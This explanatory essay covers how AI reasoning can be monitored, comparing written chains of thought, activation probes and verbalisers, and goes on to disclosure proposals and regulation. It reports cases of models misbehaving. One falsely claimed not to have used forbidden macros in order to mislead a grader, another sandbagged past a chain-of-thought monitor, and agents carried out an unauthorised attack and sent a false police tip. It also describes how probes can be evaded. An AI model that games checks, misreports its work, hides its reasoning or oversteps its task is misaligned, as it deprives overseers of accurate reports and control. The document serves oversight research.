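The method has still produced useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from very slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

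In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason, but the verbaliser's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. These descriptions added evidence of a motive, though an ordinary monitor could have caught the false claim by comparing it with the code.

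### Comparing written and hidden reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how much monitoring suffers when reasoning moves out of text. It compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One answered immediately and one wrote out its steps. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used six continuous thoughts, like those in Coconut. CODI is trained so that its internal state just before the answer matches that of a model that has written out its steps. SIM-CoT is also trained to make each thought correspond to one written step, and it comes with a decoder meant to recover that step as text.

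The models answered school mathematics problems (from GSM8k) and common-sense questions (from ECQA), with a hint in which the user suggested an answer. The suggested answer was correct, which made the hint's influence harder for a monitor to detect. If the hints had been wrong, a match between hint and answer would have been enough to reveal the influence, because the models rarely gave a particular wrong answer by themselves.

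Some of the original models hardly followed hints, so the researchers trained all four versions to do so and saved copies at different stages, to cover weak and strong reliance. Monitors saw only the run with the hint. The researchers tried:

- a simple rule that flagged every answer matching the hint;
- Qwen3-14B, a larger language model, with instructions to judge the written reasoning;
- a language model trained on labelled examples to classify the text, which for CODI and SIM-CoT included words recovered from their continuous thoughts;
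- a probe on the activations at the answer.

As in Gema and colleagues' test of monitors, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The last two monitors in the table did best overall. "New" questions come from datasets that the monitors were not trained on (SVAMP for mathematics and SIQA for common sense). Ferreira and colleagues show the scores on familiar questions only in charts, so the scores given here for those questions are calculated from the scores on new questions and the reported changes.

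| Model's reasoning | Monitor | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Common sense, familiar | Common sense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text classifier | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| None | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written | Text classifier | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Text classifier with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
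| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Text classifier with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The simple rule scored between 0.56 and 0.74 on familiar questions. Qwen3-14B scored about 0.88 on mathematics and 0.67 on common sense.

On familiar mathematics, probes almost completely made up for the missing text. Written reasoning helped on these problems because hint-driven answers often contradicted it. In one example, the model calculated 16 ÷ 20 × 100 = 80 and then gave the hinted answer, 60. Such contradictions appeared in 79% of hint-driven answers and 4% of the others. On common-sense questions, the model could usually find a plausible argument for the hinted answer, and contradictions appeared in 26% of hint-driven answers and 7% of the others. When the researchers created contradictions by swapping in reasoning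 from unrelated questions, the text classifier's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

The verbalisers gave mixed results. On mathematics, the logit lens often recovered numbers from the calculation, which raised CODI's score to 0.89, from 0.81 with the answer alone. On common sense, the lens produced mostly fragments. SIM-CoT's decoder, which was designed to make the thoughts readable, kept returning a stock phrase beginning "People".

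Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to internals than on whether the model writes out its reasoning. The figures for mathematics support this well. On new common-sense questions, however, the probe scored 0.76 for the model with written reasoning and 0.53 for SIM-CoT, barely better than guessing. The form of reasoning seems to have mattered a good deal here, and an operator who saw only the score of 0.78 on familiar questions would have had little warning.

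#### How far the results carry to larger models

The exact scores probably don't carry over to leading models, which are hundreds of times larger and reason for thousands of steps. Following a suggested answer is also a simple behaviour. Most of the probe's evidence came from the token containing the answer, whereas an agent's plan to steal data might be spread over a day's work. The researchers had trained the models to follow hints, and they cite earlier findings that continuous thoughts contribute little to this kind of question answering. They did not test looped models or whether reinforcement learning would make the evidence harder to detect.

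The broader finding, that activations can contain evidence missing from the text, has more support. Ferreira and colleagues cite one study in which activations predicted misaligned answers more reliably than written reasoning did, and another in which probes detected answers that relied on hints when the written reasoning didn't show this.

### Probes in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

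Their main difficulty was long inputs. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 4, is buried in 899,900 tokens of harmless code that each score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code alone. The probe they chose for further tests instead takes a weighted average over each stretch of 10 tokens and keeps the highest, which would be 4 in this example. They compared it with an averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, reading the request as text:

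| Detector | False alarms, ordinary requests | Missed attacks in long inputs | Missed attacks over several turns | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. It was nearly as accurate as Flash, with an error of 2.64% against 2.04% on an overall measure that gives false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. This had a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

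This is good evidence that probes can work at scale with little compute, but the task differs from monitoring a model's hidden reasoning. Security experts could label the training examples by reading them, which isn't possible for an unwritten plan. The combined system also passes the user's request to Flash whenever the probe's result is uncertain. With latent reasoning, there would be no text of the reasoning to pass on.

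### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

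One of Lindsey's reasons is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and the decline in Astra's monitorability. Another reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. He also writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team does not yet consider its translation tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so the tools are still some way from the replacement that roon predicted within a year. This judgement is more credible because the team builds the tools and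 would have reason to promote them.

### Four tests of a replacement

To replace written reasoning, a probe or verbaliser would have to do about as well on four practical points:

| | Written reasoning | Probe | Verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone the developer gives the text to | Anyone who can read the model's activations | The same people, if they can also train and run two more copies of the model |
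| How to check it | Plant an influence and see whether the text reveals it | Test it on new labelled examples | Test it indirectly, since nobody can observe a model's thoughts |
| Cost per request | A second model reads the text | Almost nothing | Hundreds of tokens for each set of activations |
| What an outsider receives | Ordinary language, possibly incomplete | A score | Ordinary language, possibly with invented details |

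#### Access

The clearest disadvantage of inspecting internal states is that companies using a closed model through an online service normally can't see its activations, so they would have to rely on the developer's probes. Written reasoning is only somewhat more accessible, because OpenAI shows outside users summaries of Astra's reasoning and not the full text.

Another difference is that saved text can be read without the model. METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning months after the Hugging Face attack, but to study activations they would have needed saved copies of them or the model itself. According to Henry, METR wrote that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

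#### Verification

A probe's accuracy is easy to measure when researchers can find out the truth. Ferreira and colleagues could do so by running each question twice, with and without the hint. Unwritten thoughts require indirect checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbaliser to look for signs that a model recognised it was in a test. Because they couldn't observe what the model believed, they checked whether these signs were more common in tests than in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations in Claude's consumer app.

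A stronger check is to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description, converted the difference into activations and added that to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which suggests that the description had captured something the model was using.

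Such edits are still unreliable. In a similar experiment, the researchers tried to change the planned rhyme in a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded about half the time. An operator who deletes a card number from a transcript can be sure that the next stage won't receive it, but can't be sure that editing activations will have the same effect. For now, these tools are better suited to logging, blocking and investigating than to editing.

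Models may also come to evade these tools. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though only when they had access to the probe or controlled the model's training. A developer who trained a model against its own probes could therefore make them unreliable, just as training against a chain of thought could make it unreliable. Taylor and colleagues examined five sources of evidence, including activations, and described how each could degrade.

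#### Cost

A probe takes little compute because it uses numbers the model has already computed. A verbaliser has to generate a passage about each set of activations it reads. If passages averaged 300 tokens, reading 50 points in a run would take 15,000 tokens, and reading every point in a 10,000-token run would take three million. Anthropic calls its method impractical for whole transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training. A developer could use probes on every run and the verbaliser only on runs the probes flag.

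Saving internal states also takes much more space than saving text. For the earlier example of a 60-layer model with 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer, saving one state per layer takes about a megabyte per token. A run of 10,000 tokens would take about 10 gigabytes, compared with roughly 40 kilobytes for its text. A developer can avoid this by keeping the text and the model and recomputing the activations when needed, but for latent reasoning it would also have to save or regenerate the continuous thoughts.

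#### Evidence that outsiders can understand

A regulator who learns that a probe scored 0.93 can do little with the number without knowing how the developer chose the examples and how often the probe raises false alarms. A verbaliser's output seems easier to understand, but a description of a model planning to deceive its user might be partly invented and would still make a strong impression in a court or a newspaper. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and seek confirmation from other methods before they trust a finding.

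Interpretability tools often fail to find a model's hidden motive. Anthropic trained a small Claude model to have one and had an automated auditor look for it without access to the training data. The auditor found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the verbaliser, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

Outsiders can at least test the methods on open models. Anthropic has released code and trained verbalisers for several of them. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, with a public demonstration. But a method that works on an open model may work less well on a closed one. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs as the closed model and reading the open model's activations. This could reveal something suspicious in the input, but not how the closed model processed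 it.

### Probes for speech and driving

Comparable tools exist for speech and driving. VoiceSHIELD is in effect a probe on Whisper's encoder. Because Whisper runs separately from the voice model, VoiceSHIELD can't show whether the voice model processed a word as "fifteen" or "fifty". To find out, the shop would need to probe the voice model's own activations, which it can't access through a closed service.

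In driving, the version of CW-Net whose concept classifier had no effect on the car is also a probe, and the output layers that produce UniAD's boxes work similarly. Like other parallel outputs, these tools can detect a cyclist who has no effect on the planner's output.

Probe labels are easier to check in voice and driving systems than in language models. They describe what someone said or whether a cyclist was there, rather than what a model intended, so engineers can compare them with a recording of the call or the road. A probe can also give its result in time to stop a refund or slow a car, whereas a verbaliser's passage of several hundred tokens would usually arrive too late for anything except an investigation.

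## What developers should disclose about readability, and who should decide

Users of a closed model usually can't find out its architecture. Outsiders learned from The Information that Astra used recurrent depth, and Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki and several colleagues criticised the publication for causing undue alarm. Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so nobody outside the company could turn the comparison into a number or check it.

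It is also unclear who has the authority to decide how much monitorability a company may give up. The day after Astra's release, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) pointed out that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor, and that nobody knows who is in charge of the outcome.

### Redwood Research's proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research asked AI companies to report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, share evidence of how easy their models are to monitor, and publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more hidden reasoning. Outside reviewers would learn more than the public:

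| | What the public would receive | What outside reviewers would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A rough range of opaque serial depths across a company's most capable models | Enough information to confirm the range |
| Monitorability | The company's views and evidence, with trade secrets removed | Unredacted results, and the chance to run their own experiments |
| Policy | The full document and any changes to it | Information that helps them to judge whether the company is complying |

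Redwood suggests that a company could report its model's opaque serial depth, the measure of hidden computation described earlier, as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated in the same way. For example, a company whose deepest model came to 23,000 steps could report that it is about twice as deep as the largest Gemma 3 model, which comes to 11,662. Anyone can download Gemma 3 and repeat the calculation, so this comparison is more useful than one with GPT-4. The company also wouldn't have to reveal how many layers its model has or which ones it repeats.

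Reporting only the number of loops would be simpler but could mislead. Suppose a model runs up to ten loops per token but, to save memory, keeps the results of only five. The sixth loop overwrites the results of the first, so the first loop on the next token can read something that took six loops to compute. If this happens at every token, the longest chain of hidden computation grows with the length of the text, even though no token gets more than ten loops.

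Redwood wants the reports to cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Otherwise, public understanding would fall behind the companies' research. Redwood adds that a company can drop an unmonitorable design more easily early on. The Hugging Face attack is another reason to include internal models, since it happened during OpenAI's own testing.

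Reviewers might not need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the reviewers. This would protect trade secrets, but it is weaker than inspecting the code. Many employees know only part of a model's design, and those who know that a figure is wrong may have a lot to lose by saying so.

Depth is also an incomplete measure, because agents could share parts of their internal states with only a small increase in depth. Redwood therefore wants companies to disclose whether agents exchange messages or keep shared memories in unreadable form. It also suggests measuring whether a new method improves what a model can do without a chain of thought by more than its overall progress would predict. Astra might have stood out on this measure even if its depth was unremarkable.

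#### Testing whether a model can hide its reasoning

Redwood suggests testing monitorability by giving a model an ordinary task along with a forbidden side task, then checking whether it can complete the side task without a monitor noticing. Testers would first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to hide what it is doing. The training is a precaution against sandbagging, because a model that deliberately hid its reasoning badly would seem easier to monitor than it is. Researchers could also examine real misbehaviour for the largest steps of reasoning that the model never wrote down. Reviews would take place regularly, perhaps every six months.

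Outside testers had much less access to Astra. According to OpenAI, the testing organisation Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and sabotage, and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of them. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use an older model, GPT-5.5, to compare how often each model mentioned being tested. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had so little time.

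#### The policy and the cost to trade secrets

In its policy, each company would explain which architectures it considers risky, what test results would convince it that one was acceptable, and how it would weigh performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff goes into such architectures, so that debate can start before a model is finished.

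Redwood admits that its proposal would require companies to share some intellectual property, but considers the disclosure strongly in the public interest. Some of the proposed disclosures would reveal much more than others. A depth figure reveals little about how to build a model, but if a company disclosed that it had moved a fifth of its research computing to looped models, its rivals would learn that it expected those models to work.

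### What companies have promised

OpenAI made its clearest commitment in Astra's system card, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". It made an exception for cases where it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training. Gizmodo noted that the company did not explain how it might define the limit, though OpenAI said it would share more about its approach in the coming months. OpenAI also wrote that monitoring could use activations or "confessions", a model's own reports of its misbehaviour, instead of the chain of thought.

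OpenAI could base a limit on tests it already runs. In one, it told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor reading the chain of thought detected this sandbagging in less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could promise, for example, not to release any model with a detection rate below 50%. That promise would be easy to understand and check, and it would have ruled out releasing Astra. OpenAI released Astra because its alignment tests suggested that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions, but successful sandbagging could make such tests less reliable.

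OpenAI's study of 10 November adds to the case for a precise limit. In it, the company calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommended four norms in January 2026. Developers should publish monitorability tests and report the results, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", prefer architectures that need written reasoning, and use monitorability scores to guide their technical decisions. The second and third norms apply only "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Because the loops reportedly improved the model's performance, all else was not equal, and it is hard to say whether Astra went against these recommendations.

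The Forum does not recommend publishing internal chains of thought, because developers might feel pressure to tidy them up for readers. Pachocki gives a similar reason for hiding from users the reasoning of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Stopping competitors from training on that reasoning was a secondary reason. Redwood's plan to show unredacted results to a few reviewers would create less of this pressure than publication.

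OpenAI has acted on the Forum's first norm. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets from its monitorability tests and the code that calculates the scores. Other companies can now run many of the same tests, but outsiders still need access to a closed model's full reasoning to use them properly.

Anthropic has had less reason to make such commitments. Redwood Research observed that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring, so preserving it was not a top priority for the company. Google DeepMind has contributed the depth measure and acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models. These disclosures are useful, but they don't commit the company to a limit.

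### A rule about architecture or about results

Companies could promise to avoid certain architectures, or to keep their models monitorable by whatever means they choose. A contributor to the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* tentatively preferred the second promise to none, but thought its supporters had not answered the strongest arguments for the first under current competition between companies. Korbak also hoped that leading companies would jointly commit never to train a large recurrent model, or any other kind that people can't monitor.

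A company can check whether a design complies with an architectural rule before spending money on training. But the rule might forbid a design that is easy to monitor, such as DiffusionGemma. It would also miss most of Astra's decline if, as seems likely, the loops were only a minor cause.

A rule about results covers every cause, but the company finds out whether it has complied only after training, when it has a finished product and a strong incentive to interpret the tests generously. Redwood's policy proposal combines the two approaches. High opaque serial depth would lead to extra testing, and the company would state beforehand what results it needed to see.

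### Who should set the limit

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models readable, but each developer may fear losing to competitors that don't. Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. The right choice depends on the "monitorability tax". They use this term more broadly than OpenAI does, to mean a developer's overall cost of preserving monitorability compared with the benefit to society.

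The *SMELT* experiments give a rough idea of part of that cost. Loops saved 6.8% to 18.0% of the training computation for mixture-of-experts models, so a developer that gave them up would need about 7% to 22% more (1 ÷ 0.932 ≈ 1.07 and 1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22). A company might accept that increase voluntarily if its rivals did too. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for the largest models. Without a law, companies would find it much harder to give up a technique that halved costs.

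Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, argued for audits during the Astra dispute. He compared the online argument to people guessing at a listed company's finances instead of relying on audited accounts. He wants legislation under which independent experts examine companies' architectural decisions and report their views to the government and the public. Pachocki would go further and turn companies' own safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Unlike an audit alone, a mandatory bar could stop a company from continuing when its model becomes harder to monitor. Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling as needed until such bars exist, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

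The comparison with accounting is imperfect because financial auditors work from established standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Redwood's depth report would at least give auditors a definite claim to check, though they still couldn't say what depth was safe.

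Achiam objects to making readable reasoning a principle because he expects it to fail eventually. That is a good reason for a law not to require a chain of thought in English forever, but a weaker objection to requiring companies to show that they can monitor their models, by that or any other method.

He also objects to publishing technical methods because this helps other developers catch up with the leading companies, and he thinks only an extraordinary public benefit can justify such a disclosure. His objection applies more to a newspaper report than to a confidential review. Researchers had already published several looped models, so competitors mainly learned from the Astra report that OpenAI had found the technique worth using. That could still be valuable to them.

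#### Accountability after an incident

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, a November article in the legal publication Lawfare, argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinise. They begin with the year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, which they call a "conspiracy", and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department.

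The agents in the Hugging Face investigation wrote down that the attack was outside their task. Without that record, OpenAI might have described the same actions as confusion, and outsiders would have had trouble proving otherwise. The difference matters because courts and regulators often treat a deliberate act more severely than a mistake. A company can still be responsible for harm whatever its model was "thinking", but without such records it would be harder to establish what went wrong and whether the company should have prevented it.

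### What driving regulators require

Driving regulators can demand evidence without requiring a readable step inside the driving system. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically and is used in the EU and Japan, among other places. Manufacturers must test the system on a track, in scenarios such as another car cutting in, and give the approval authority documents about its safety design. The car must also carry a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. In the US, the road-safety regulator has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

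The UN recorder has to store a readable history of what the system did, but it doesn't have to store the objects the system detected or the paths it predicted. An end-to-end network can therefore meet the requirement without producing either. In a crash like Uber's, the required log might show when emergency braking began, but not the changing labels that explained why it began so late.

AI developers face looser requirements on evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could report an attack by its agents on time but have kept no chains of thought for investigators to read.

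Evidence of behaviour is also less informative for agents than for cars. A regulator can have another car cut in and measure how soon the system brakes, and there is no reason to expect the system to behave differently when watched. Some language models recognise tests and may change their behaviour. The harms agents can cause are also too varied for a fixed set of trials to cover, so investigators need a record of the model's reasoning more than they do for cars.

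Lawmakers could require developers to keep agents' raw reasoning, tool calls and outputs for a fixed period and give them to investigators after a serious incident. Text takes up little space, so storage would be cheap. The rule would preserve the readable steps that agents produce, but it wouldn't stop a developer from adopting an architecture that produces fewer of them.
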